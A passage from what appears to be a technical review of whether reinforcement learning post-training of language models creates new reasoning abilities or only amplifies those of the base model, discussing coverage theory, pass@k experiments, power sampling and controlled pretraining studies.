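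Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes $N$ answers and a scorer picks the best. They also prove that next-token training can give good coverage even when the model's loss is high. The loss on a whole answer tends to grow with the answer's length, and a few outputs to which the model assigns almost no probability can dominate it. Coverage depends only on how many such outputs there are. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the model's divergence from the data kept falling during training while its coverage sometimes got worse. For large $N$, coverage predicted best-of-N success better than divergence did.

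The theorem assumes that some setting of the model's weights reproduces the data distribution exactly, and that prompts have the same distribution in pretraining and further training. To apply it to a particular task, Chen and colleagues also assume that good answers to that task appear reasonably often in the data. The result therefore explains how a model gets its coverage from its corpus. They prove that coverage is necessary for best-of-N, but say that the minimum conditions for RL remain unclear.

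Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, address RL directly. Their coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which the ideal solution raises the probability of any output:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

In the 0.1 per cent example, the ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.001, or 900, which is close to the 1,000 samples the model needs on average to produce one correct answer.

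They prove that for some tasks, any algorithm of the kind they study must either draw on the order of $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ samples, or exponentially many in $1/\beta$ if that is smaller, or obtain rewards for a sizeable fraction of all possible answers. The proof uses a task with a single hidden answer and no useful clues to it, so an algorithm can only search blindly through the model's settings or sample until it draws the answer.

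Foster and colleagues assume a simplified model with fixed internal features and one trainable layer on top. They also assume that this model can represent the ideal solution and that the algorithm learns about the model only by sampling from it. Their bound describes the worst case, so a real mathematics problem, where a partial idea may lead to the next, could be much easier. The bound also applies to computation rather than feedback. Even with poor coverage, an algorithm that chooses carefully which answers to have scored needs relatively few scores, but no known version runs efficiently.

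Both the formula and this theorem include a KL penalty, but the limit can remain without one. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) shows this for RL with fixed features, as before, and exactly one correct answer per prompt. If the base model gives that answer a probability of $\alpha$, the number of scored attempts needed grows roughly as $1/\alpha$. If the base model does no better than random guessing, the number can grow as $k^N$, where $N$ is the length of the answer in tokens and $k$ is the number of possible tokens at each position.

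If a program checks each token as the model writes it, the number of checks grows only as $N \times k$. For a 20-token answer with ten options at each position, that means 200 checks instead of $10^{20}$. Few real tasks come with a program that can check every step, and most have many acceptable answers. But the comparison shows that the obstacle depends on the kind of feedback as well as on the base model.

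### Accessible support

Li and Liu describe the same mathematics in terms borrowed from physics. A physical system at a given temperature settles into a balance between low energy and disorder, and the quantity it minimises is its free energy. In their version, a high reward corresponds to low energy, $\beta$ acts as the temperature, and the KL penalty takes the place of the disorder term. They extend the account to SFT by asking what reward would have turned the base model into the distribution of the example answers. The answer is

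$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{demo}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $p_{\text{demo}}$ is the distribution of the examples.

The same calculation works for any target distribution, as long as $\pi_0$ gives some probability to every output the target can produce. For example, if $\pi_0$ is a network with random weights and the target is a frontier model, all of pretraining can be described as reweighting. This is awkward for the elicitation view, because saying that RL reweights the base model's outputs rules out almost nothing unless one also says how far the probabilities may move and how rare the useful outputs were to begin with.

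Li and Liu add this with the idea of accessible support, their term for the set of behaviours within a model's practical reach. Besides sampling, search and training, their budget limits how far the model may move from its starting point. They compare the possibilities to a landscape:

| Region | Behaviours in it | What training has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Basin | Common under ordinary sampling | Make them more consistent |
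| Tail | Rare, but found with enough attempts | Select and amplify them |
| Behind a barrier | Dependent on a run of unlikely steps | Change how the model searches |
| Outside the support | Never produced | Bring in new information |

The region a behaviour falls in depends on the sampling budget. An answer that appears once in 10,000 attempts is in the tail for an evaluator who draws a million samples, but an RL run with 64 attempts per prompt will usually miss it. The evaluator may therefore conclude that the base model already had an ability that this RL run was unlikely to elicit directly.

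Li and Liu concede that there is no single correct way to measure accessible support. Their framework lets researchers state claims about elicitation precisely, but it can't show by itself that any particular RL run stayed within that support.

### Does the formula imply a ceiling?

There are several weaknesses in the argument from the formula that RL can never take a model beyond what its base model could do.

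The rule about zero probability hardly ever applies, because language models compute probabilities with softmax, a function that gives every token a probability above zero. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that every finite answer the generation rules permit therefore has a probability above zero too. Sampling settings that discard unlikely tokens do create zeros, but a developer can turn those settings off.

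If an output is rare but not impossible, the $1/\beta$ needed to make it common rises slowly with its rarity. Raising a success rate to 90 per cent requires $1/\beta$ to be 9.1 when starting from 1 in 1,000, and 29.8 when starting from 1 in a trillion. But the number of attempts needed to see a single success grows from a thousand to a trillion. Any practical ceiling must therefore come from the difficulty of finding good answers, since the ideal solution could reach almost any output with a small enough $\beta$.

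Developers can also use a weak penalty or none. Wu and colleagues describe the KL term as optional in RLVR. If $\beta$ is zero, any model that always answers correctly is optimal, and the formula no longer gives a single solution or ties the solution to $\pi_0$.

Some developers keep the penalty but periodically replace $\pi_0$ with the current model. ProRL, a long-running RL recipe whose models Wu and colleagues studied, does this. If training reached the ideal solution in each period between replacements, the reweightings would multiply. With $\beta = 0.25$ throughout, a success rate of 0.1 per cent would rise to 5 per cent in the first period, 75 per cent in the second and 99 per cent in the third.

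RL may keep a model close to its starting point even without an explicit penalty for moving away. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) proves that when a model trains on its own samples, each update keeps it near the model that produced them. This bound applies to each update separately, so hundreds of small updates can still add up to a large change. The paper also cites evidence that the final model stays fairly close to the original, but this is an empirical finding that does not follow from the bound.

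The formula also treats each prompt separately, but training a real network on one problem can change its answers to others. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) gives some evidence that RL can help a model solve problems it at first appears unable to solve, using a method that needs no answer key. The paper tracked 3,795 problems on which the model had failed all eight of its first attempts. The cumulative share solved at least once in eight attempts rose to about 65 per cent during training.

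However, eight failures are weak evidence that the model couldn't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem 10 per cent of the time has a 43 per cent chance of failing eight times in a row. The model could probably solve some of these problems occasionally from the start, and the experiment can't distinguish them from problems that became solvable because the model had learned from other problems.

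The formula describes only the end result of training that works perfectly, whereas RL samples from a model that keeps changing during training. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that training on problems of graded difficulty can lead a model to solve progressively harder ones. If difficulty increases in moderate steps, the model starts to succeed at the next level before it has mastered the current one, but if the gaps are large, training stalls for long periods.

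This is consistent with Foster and colleagues' theorem, in which nothing easier leads up to the hidden answer. The initial success rate on a hard problem is a good guide to how much training it takes to solve that problem in isolation. But it can greatly overstate the training needed when the training set also contains easier problems that teach the same skills.

The changing distribution can also reduce performance. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that RLVR tends to favour whichever correct solution was most likely at the start. On problems where correct solutions were rare, it can make them rarer and a confident wrong answer more likely. Neither would happen under the formula, which preserves the relative probabilities of correct answers and raises the success rate on every problem. Real training can therefore do better or worse than the ideal reweighting, and the formula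 alone isn't enough to predict which problems a model will become able or unable to solve.

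## Whether RL solves problems the base model cannot

One direct test of the elicitation view is to give a model many attempts at the same problems before and after RL, and compare which problems each version solves at least once. If RL only makes existing answers more frequent, the earlier version should eventually solve everything the later one can. In the best-known test of this kind, Yue and colleagues found that the earlier version caught up and usually went on to solve more problems than the later one.

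### Base models that overtake their RL versions

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues used true base models, namely Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The RL versions of these models came from SimpleRL-Zoo, an open project that had applied GRPO without prior SFT and rewarded only correct answers. The test sets ranged from the grade-school problems of GSM8K to AIME 2024, which has thirty problems from a demanding American school competition. The models wrote up to 128 answers per problem on most sets and up to 1,024 on the two competition sets, AIME and AMC. The base and RL versions used the same prompt without worked examples, the same limit of 16,384 tokens, and the same temperature of 0.6 (temperature controls how random the choice of each token is).

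With one attempt per problem, the RL versions did better in every test, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL version by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues also tested Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two RL models known for strong AIME results. With one attempt per problem on AIME 2024, these models led their base models by nearly 30 points, but the base models still overtook them as the number of attempts increased.

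The lists of solved problems also support the elicitation view. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems, while its RL version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a batch of about fifty programming problems, the model solved 23 before RL and 20 afterwards, and only one of the 20 was a problem it had not solved before. On Minerva, RL increased both the number of problems the model almost always solved and the number it never solved.

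The programming and vision experiments gave similar curves, but the programming models and the model that answered questions about diagrams had already been through instruction tuning or distillation. These experiments therefore tested what RL adds to models after such training, rather than to base models.

### Lucky guesses and remembered answers

An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64 per cent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A base model gives more varied answers than its RL version, so over many attempts it might overtake the RL version by guessing more widely.

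Yue and colleagues tried to rule out lucky guesses in two ways. They asked the 7-billion-parameter base model for AIME answers without any working, and removed the problems it sometimes got right. The curves still crossed on the remaining 18 problems. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5 per cent of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the RL version for 23 of its 25. On the filtered AIME problems, the base model had sound reasoning for five of six, leaving out one unclear case, and the RL version for four of six.

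Luck is an even less likely explanation in programming, where an answer has to pass every unit test. The hand checks are convincing for GSM8K, but the AIME sample is tiny, and nobody checked the reasoning on Minerva, where the 9-point gap appeared.

Contaminated benchmarks are harder to deal with. A base model may have been trained on the test problems and their answers. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) counts such contamination among the main weaknesses of reasoning benchmarks. It wouldn't obviously favour the base model in Yue and colleagues' comparison, since the RL version started from the same weights and so with the same memorised solutions. But it would change the meaning of the result, because recalling a solution once in five hundred attempts doesn't show that a model could reason its way to one. Some of the evidence is less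 exposed to this problem, such as the results on LiveCodeBench, whose programming problems date from August 2024 to January 2025 and so had little time to enter the corpora of the models tested.

### Is the loss of coverage a fault of the algorithm?

RL could narrow a model's range because of the way developers currently do it, rather than because of anything inherent in RL. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms on the same 7-billion-parameter base model, training on 2,000 competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH and testing on 821 others. They also followed one of the algorithms, GRPO, over a longer run:

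| | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 steps, GRPO had more than doubled the first-attempt score and lost almost no coverage. Over the next 300 steps, it gained about three more points at k = 1 on the Omni-MATH test and lost more than four at k = 256. The other algorithms ended between 67.0 and 69.7 per cent at k = 256, and three of the six matched or slightly exceeded the base model. On MATH500, an easier set, all six were a little above the base model. In these results, RL did not always narrow coverage, but none of the six algorithms widened it by more than about a point.

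Reduced variety explains part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of an RL-trained model until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Sampling 32 answers per prompt instead of eight during training also helped a little. In their test, adding a KL penalty left the first-attempt score about the same but considerably reduced coverage at k = 128, although one might expect the penalty to protect rare answers.

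### Longer training and larger models

The ProRL paper argues that the pattern Yue and colleagues found appears only in domains where the base model was already well trained, and that RL can reach new solutions in other domains if it runs for long enough. The starting model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, had already been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so the comparison is again with a model that had training beyond pretraining. Steven Byrnes points out that ProRL's published curves stop at 256 attempts, which leaves open whether the starting model would have caught up with more attempts.

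Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested its models on 3,404 questions with far more attempts per question. They allowed 4,096 or 8,192 attempts in mathematics and up to 16,384 on a set of logic puzzles that includes tasks ProRL had identified as hard for the starting model. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved.

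Some of these gains and losses must be due to chance. If both versions solve a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average, and each gets 8,192 attempts, there is a 23 per cent chance that only the RL version solves it and the same chance that only the earlier version does. Chance should therefore produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain the difference between 48 and 175. But because some of the 48 gains must be due to chance, they can't be counted as 48 new abilities.

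The results varied by puzzle. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised the first-attempt score from 12 to 96 per cent, but the base model and the RL version both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts, as the elicitation view would predict. The RL version kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts shown on three other puzzles: completing a one-dimensional pattern, planning the movement of boxes, and colouring a graph with 20 vertices. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the RL version led by 28 per cent to 4 on the first attempt but trailed by 30 to 40 after 1,024 attempts.

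The answer to the leg-counting puzzle is one number, whereas a plan or a colouring has many parts that must all be right. The starting model's late successes at counting legs are therefore more likely to include lucky guesses than ProRL's gains on planning are. In Wu and colleagues' AIME result, the starting model solved 93.3 per cent of problems within 8,192 attempts and ProRL's first model solved 83.3 per cent. The same doubt applies there, because random guessing would solve practically every AIME problem in that many attempts.

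Prolonged training thus seems to have widened coverage on a few tasks, but coverage still fell overall. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, Wu and colleagues found that coverage rose above its initial level partway through training but ended below it.

Results from small models may also not hold for larger ones, which might have more half-learned skills for RL to combine. Two 14-billion-parameter models that Wu and colleagues tested lost much less than ProRL's. Both lost 23 questions, while one gained 8 and the other 16. However, they already solved most of the questions before RL, which left less to gain, and they differed from the smaller models in many ways besides size. Yue and colleagues' 9-point gap on Minerva came from their largest base model, with 32 billion parameters, so these results show no clear sign that the loss disappears as models grow. Outside researchers can't repeat the test on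 a frontier laboratory's systems unless the laboratory also releases the versions from before RL.

Tool use might also change the result. In the experiments described so far, a model writes a whole answer before it receives a score. An agent that runs a command gets back text it may have been unable to predict, such as an error message or the contents of a file, and can correct its plan before the final check. Yue and colleagues suggest this kind of repeated interaction as one way RL might produce behaviour beyond the base model's usual outputs, but their experiments did not test it.

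### New solutions from a teacher

Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an RL version of it and a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model scored well above the base model at every value of k, whereas the RL version's advantage shrank and disappeared as k grew.

This shows that further training can expand the range of problems a model of this size can solve, but not where the teacher's abilities came from. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, had gone through large-scale RL on a much larger network, so RL may have produced part of what the student learned by imitation.

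In a more closely matched comparison, Wu and colleagues trained the same base model on the same problems with either SFT or DAPO, an RL algorithm. At 256 attempts, SFT kept or widened coverage on all six benchmarks, while RL widened it on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 and narrowed it on the other four. On Minerva, RL was ahead on the first attempt, at 40.8 per cent against 36.0, but behind after 256, at 55.2 against 66.9.

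*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* combines the two methods in an attempt to get past the point where every sampled answer fails. Each round has three steps:

1. The model attempts every training problem 256 times, which sorts the problems by how soon the first correct answer appears.
2. A teacher model writes solutions to between 20 and 43 problems that the current model solves rarely or never, and the model learns from them by SFT.
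3. GRPO then trains the model on problems from a difficulty range suited to its current level.

After three rounds, average coverage at 256 attempts across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 was 9.8 points higher than at the start. Ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. Summed across five models, the paper's count of problems unsolved within 256 attempts was 538 at the start. The curriculum made 226 of these solvable, but the count at the end was 350, so 38 problems that had been solvable at the start must have become unsolved.

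The teacher's solutions added outside information, so these gains can't be credited to RL alone, despite the paper's title. Twenty examples is far fewer than ordinary distillation uses, but they targeted exactly the problems at the edge of the model's ability. The tables compare the starting model, ordinary RL and the full method. They don't show how much RL added to the wider coverage, because they leave out a model trained on the teacher's examples without RL afterwards.

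The starting points are also problematic, because the paper calls all five "base models" although two are instruction-tuned and one is distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt and only 16.7 per cent within 256 attempts, which is surprisingly poor for a model made to reason about mathematics. Perhaps the test settings cut off its answers or rejected their format. If so, some of the improvement after training would come from adapting to the test. Ordinary RL also gave very uneven results. It raised Qwen3-8B's coverage on AIME 2025 by 24 points, more than the curriculum did, and lowered Llama's on MATH500 by 18 points. The average change was near zero, but in some cases RL without any teacher appeared to widen coverage a great deal.

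### Twenty steps in a row

As the earlier 40-step example showed, greater reliability at each step can turn a hopeless task into a feasible one. For a task of twenty independent steps, where one mistake spoils the result, the chances are:

| Success at each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> |
| 50% | about 1 in a million |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 95% | 36% |

If RL raised a model's reliability at each step of a long task from 10 to 95 per cent, the improvement would look like a new ability on a pass@k test, even with k at 16,384.

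RL would have to start with shorter tasks, as with the graded problems described earlier. With a 10 per cent chance of getting each step right, the model completes a two-step task about once in a hundred attempts, which is often enough for some groups of answers to contain a correct one.

Byrnes accepts that RL can raise success on long tasks in this way but calls it elicitation. In his view, going from 10 to 95 per cent on steps the model already knew can't reasonably be called a solution path that the base model lacked. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion from the same arithmetic. They define a capability as being able to solve the whole problem, so a model that fails after exhaustive sampling lacks the capability, however well it performs the separate steps.

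They also tested the argument on four algebraic systems, which they invented to avoid contamination and presented as, for example, knitting instructions or the rotors of a cipher machine. In the cipher system, the model combines two triples of letters by adding their positions in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and starting again after Z, so that A,C,Z combined with B,B,C gives B,D,B. They used GRPO to train small versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma, with between 3 and 12 billion parameters, on 12,800 problems with a single operation each, then tested them on 800 problems that needed between two and five operations. The paper calls these base models, although most had already been through instruction tuning.

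On some test problems, a model had failed all 128 attempts before RL. After RL, the success rate reached at least one in eight on 22.6 per cent of these problems, and averaged 60 per cent across that group. The models had never received a reward for a problem with more than one operation, yet RL improved their results on longer problems. This contradicts the simplest version of the claim that RL can only reinforce what the model samples during training.

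Wang and colleagues also tested the models on each step separately, giving them the correct result of the previous step, and multiplied the success rates. The product predicted success on the whole problem fairly well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. This supports their explanation that the models solved longer problems because they had become more reliable at single steps. But the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some operations they had previously mastered.

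But 128 attempts are too few to show that an ability was absent. The paper gives the example of a five-step problem on which a model succeeds 30 per cent of the time at each step, and so solves the whole problem about once in 412 attempts. It would have a 27 per cent chance of solving it within 128 attempts and a 92 per cent chance within 1,024. More attempts might therefore have solved some of the 22.6 per cent. The average reward was also close to zero when training began, even on single operations. If the models were failing partly because they wrote their answers in the wrong notation, RL may have taught them the notation rather than better algebra.

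The two sides disagree less than the labels suggest. Wang and colleagues accept that RL may not give a model new knowledge, and Byrnes doesn't deny that it makes long tasks possible. They differ over whether an ability means being able to take each step or being able to complete the whole task. For someone deciding whether to let an agent run a laboratory's computers, the whole task matters more, since a system that always fails poses different risks from one that succeeds one time in three. The individual steps matter more for whether RL could take a model beyond what people have written down. If the base model had no chance of making one of the twenty steps, it would still fail the task even if RL made it perfectly reliable on the other nineteen.

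Multiplying the success rates of single steps also oversimplifies real work. A programmer who introduces a bug can usually run the program, notice the bug and fix it, so one mistake need not spoil the result. RL might then raise the overall success rate by teaching the model to check its work, without improving the individual steps. Errors can also be correlated, as when misreading the question ruins every later step. The estimate could be too low when mistakes can be fixed, and wrong in either direction when errors are correlated.

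### Reaching RL scores without RL

If a base model already gives good answers a reasonable probability, a cleverer way of sampling might find them with no further training at all. Karan and Du proposed such a method in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025). It draws answers from what they call the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power $\alpha$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

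$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

This favours answers that are already likely under the base model. The resulting distribution has the same form as the ideal solution for RL with a KL penalty, with $\log \pi_0$ in place of the reward and $1/\beta$ equal to $\alpha - 1$. The method therefore needs no answer key, but it relies on likely answers tending to be correct.

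Lowering the temperature also favours likely text, but one token at a time. A later paper with nearly the same title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), stresses the difference. Suppose a base model starts its answer with token A 40 per cent of the time and, after A, always continues the same way. It starts with token B the other 60 per cent of the time and then chooses evenly among six continuations, so each of those answers has a probability of 10 per cent. With $\alpha = 4$, the power distribution starts with A about 98 per cent of the time, because the single answer after A is much likelier than any answer after B. Applying the same power to the first token alone would produce A only 16 per cent of the time, because B is the likelier first token.

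Nobody can compute the sum over all possible answers, so Karan and Du use a standard statistical method called Metropolis–Hastings. The program writes part of an answer, picks a random point in it, and has the base model rewrite everything after that point. It keeps or rejects the new version using a rule that favours text that is more probable under the base model. After several attempts, it extends the answer and repeats the process. Karan and Du report first-attempt scores about as high as those of a leading RL method, and sometimes higher.

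RL takes a lot of computation, but a developer runs it only once, whereas this method adds computation to every answer. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, repeated the method with its original settings, which divide an answer into 16 blocks and try ten rewrites after each block. If the rewrites start at points spread evenly over the text so far, the model writes about 43 tokens for every token in a final answer that fills all 16 blocks.

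Two later papers try to reduce this computation. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes the original sampler as impractically slow and reports comparable accuracy from a different sampler that is 7 to 40 times faster. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) attributes the wasted computation to choosing at random where to cut an answer and rewrite the rest. Most tokens are nearly certain given what came before, so rewriting from those points changes little. The paper proposes concentrating on the few points where the next token is uncertain.

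Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling fell well short of RL. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and no SFT, and compared the RL version with several ways of sampling from the base model:

| Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 71.1% | 10.0% | 9.6% |
| Always the likeliest token | 71.8% | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| Power sampling | 73.5% | 9.6% | 13.8% |
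| After RL | 84.4% | 23.1% | 22.9% |

On MATH500, power sampling gained about two points over ordinary sampling, while RL gained thirteen. On AIME, power sampling did no better overall than always choosing the most likely token, perhaps partly because it struggled with long answers. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2 per cent with ordinary sampling to 22.4 per cent with power sampling, and more responses ended in repetition. All methods had a limit of 8,192 tokens, so a higher limit might help. For now, the claim that sampling can rival RL has better support on moderately hard benchmarks, where the base model's most likely answers are often right, than on hard ones.

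Zhang and colleagues then tried to find out how few token choices the base model needed from the RL version to get the same results. They ran both models side by side on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, after removing duplicates of the older problems from the RL training data. The base model wrote each answer, but wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token, the program used the RL version's choice. This happened at about 4 per cent of positions, or roughly 250 tokens in an average response, and raised the first-attempt score from 10.0 to 18.4 per cent. The full RL version scored 19.3 per cent.

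One of those tokens accounted for about a third of the gain from RL. The RL version usually began with the word "Alright", and when Zhang and colleagues made the base model begin with it too, with no other help, its score rose to 13.2 per cent. A single ordinary word can hardly have taught the model any mathematics, so this part of the gain looks like elicitation. The later tokens contributed more, and simple substitutes for them didn't work as well. Having the base model use its own most likely token wherever the two models disagreed raised the score only to 14.7 per cent, and fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" also fell short.

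The experiment shows that the base model could write the other 96 per cent of a successful solution once it had borrowed the decisive tokens from a model trained with RL, but not that it could have chosen those tokens without help. The mixture also kept more variety than the RL version. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5 per cent of the AIME problems, against 61.4 per cent for the RL version, so it is possible to get RL's higher first-attempt scores without losing as much coverage as RL does.

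## Controlled experiments in which the pretraining is known

When we don't know what is in a base model's pretraining corpus, its successes and failures are equally hard to interpret. A correct answer may be memorised, and if the model never solves a problem, an outsider can't tell whether the corpus lacked the necessary skill or the model has the skill but rarely uses it. Most of the experiments described so far have this weakness. Many used Qwen models, and Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Echo Chamber* that Qwen's developer has not disclosed the synthetic mathematics and code in the models' pretraining data.

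Some researchers control the relevant training data in their experiments. They either train small networks from scratch on a corpus they chose, or teach an existing model artificial skills and keep track of which ones it has been trained on. This makes cause and effect much easier to see, but the models are small and the tasks are simple.

### Learning to combine two functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model separate functions, such as f and g, without showing it combinations such as f(g(x)), where the output of g becomes the input of f. They then used RL to test whether the model could learn to combine the functions. Their published data include 118,000 examples for the first stage and 500,000 RL problems at each of two levels.

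The model learned to combine the functions, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that RL can create new skills out of old ones. The ability also carried over to a second task, where the model had already learned the separate skills but had never received RL on combined problems. Yuan and colleagues report that next-token training on the same data produced neither result, so the additional data alone can't explain the improvement.

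*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found a similar difference between imitation and RL in Llama-3.2-1B. One version of the model learned combined problems directly by SFT, while the other learned the separate skills by SFT and then practised combinations with RL. The first scored 10.46 per cent on a zero-shot test of generalisation and the second scored 36.93 per cent, but the first did better on problems that resembled its training examples.

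According to a comment posted with Yuan and colleagues' paper, the RL version's lead shrinks on easy problems but widens on hard ones as the number of attempts per problem increases. This is evidence of a new skill, but not proof, because a lead can widen with more attempts before it disappears. If RL raises the success rate on a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, the lead is about 10 percentage points with one attempt and 99 with fifty, but it nearly disappears after several tens of thousands of attempts.

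Other experiments suggest that RL can improve a model's ability to combine skills only if the model has already seen a few examples of combining them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), each problem chained several calculations in a finite field, a system of arithmetic with a limited set of numbers. When the SFT examples included chains of two calculations, RL extended the ability to chains of three to five. RL brought no improvement when the examples included only separate calculations, even though the model could perform each one. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

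It also matters whether RL rewards combining skills or only using each one separately. *OMEGA* (2025) used RL to train models on pairs of mathematical skills, one skill at a time. The models often scored above 69 per cent on each skill, but in almost every case they failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that practice on separate skills was often not enough for combined tasks, though practice on combined tasks improved the separate skills too. In Wang and colleagues' algebra experiment, described earlier, however, practice on single operations did make the models better at problems with several. Perhaps a model can chain operations as long as it performs each one reliably, while many of OMEGA's problems require it to work out how two methods fit together.

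*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) explains its own results in much the same way. It used RL to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, to write programs that simulate moving objects. On new combinations, such as a moving box with gravity added, the success rate rose from near zero to between 60 and 70 per cent. The paper attributes this to the ability of a program to join two simulation modules without new reasoning steps. The success rate stayed near zero when the objects moved in a qualitatively new way, such as along special periodic paths.

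The structure of a combination also affects how soon a model learns it. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers into an expression equal to a target. After RL, their models could solve puzzles with more numbers than in training and produce expressions with new structures. The models mastered balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones, and remained unreliable on those nested on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)).

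### Problems just beyond the pretraining data

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled every stage of training. They trained a network with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems. A program generated each problem by linking several quantities, then turned it into a story about something like animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They measured difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations a problem needed, which ranged from 2 to 10 in pretraining. They counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate step was right, which made lucky guesses very unlikely.

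The team then used GRPO to train copies of this model on 200,000 samples from one of four ranges of difficulty. The effect on pass@128 depended on both the training and the test problems:

| Operations in the test problem | Base model within 128 attempts | Effect of RL on pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10, as in pretraining | Solves nearly all | None, whichever problems RL used |
| 11 to 14 | Solves some | Improves if RL used problems with 11 to 14 operations |
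| 15 to 20 | Solves almost none | Improves if RL used problems with 11 to 14 operations |

The largest improvement was 42 points. In the first row, RL raised the first-attempt score but not coverage, which resembles the result of Yue and colleagues. In the last row, RL improved the model's results on problems harder than any it had been rewarded for solving, which their experiments did not show.

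Zhang and colleagues describe the most useful RL problems as those at the model's edge of competence. The model usually fails these problems on the first attempt but solves them at least once in many attempts. They suit GRPO, which needs both successes and failures in a group of attempts at the same problem.

In another experiment, the team varied how much of the pretraining data came from a second story setting. The pretraining data contained problems of up to 20 operations in the first setting, but only two-operation problems in the second. The RL problems were split evenly between the two settings. When the second setting made up none or only 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, RL failed to teach the model to solve problems in it. With 1 per cent, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. Pass@128 rose by as much as 60 points.

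To compare mid-training with RL, the team converted the cost of RL into an equivalent number of training tokens:

$$T_{\text{RL}} \approx \tfrac{5}{3}\, N\, r\, L$$

where $N$ is the number of RL problems, $r$ the number of attempts at each and $L$ the length of an attempt in tokens. With six attempts of 2,048 tokens, a single RL problem costs about as much as 20,000 tokens of mid-training. Both stages used problems with 11 to 14 operations. On new problems of that difficulty, the model had the best first-attempt score when only a fifth of the compute went to RL. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, it did better when RL received four fifths. Combining the two stages beat RL alone by 10.8 points on these harder problems, so even the runs that benefited most from RL needed some mid-training first.

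Part of the remaining difficulty came from the reward. When the team rewarded correct intermediate steps as well as correct answers, the first-attempt score on the harder problems rose by a further 4 to 5 points. The gain is small compared with the theoretical advantage of step-by-step feedback described earlier, but the model already had some skill.

### Which way of solving a problem wins

During pretraining, a model may learn several ways of solving the same problem. Zhao and colleagues studied which of these RL would amplify. They trained networks with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on mathematical text mixed with up to three collections of solved problems. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contained short programs, each in its own style, and OpenMathInstruct2 contained solutions in prose, so the team could tell which collection each of the model's answers imitated. They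 then ran RL on problems from GSM8K and rewarded only correct answers.

A small model trained on all three collections gave nearly all its answers in the TinyGSM format by the end of its first pass through the RL problems. Accuracy rose fastest during that pass, while coverage at 64 attempts fell slightly by the end of training. With a KL penalty ten times as strong, the model still gave some answers in prose, coverage stayed stable, and first-attempt accuracy changed little. Yue and colleagues had found that a KL penalty reduced coverage, so its effect seems to depend on the model and the settings.

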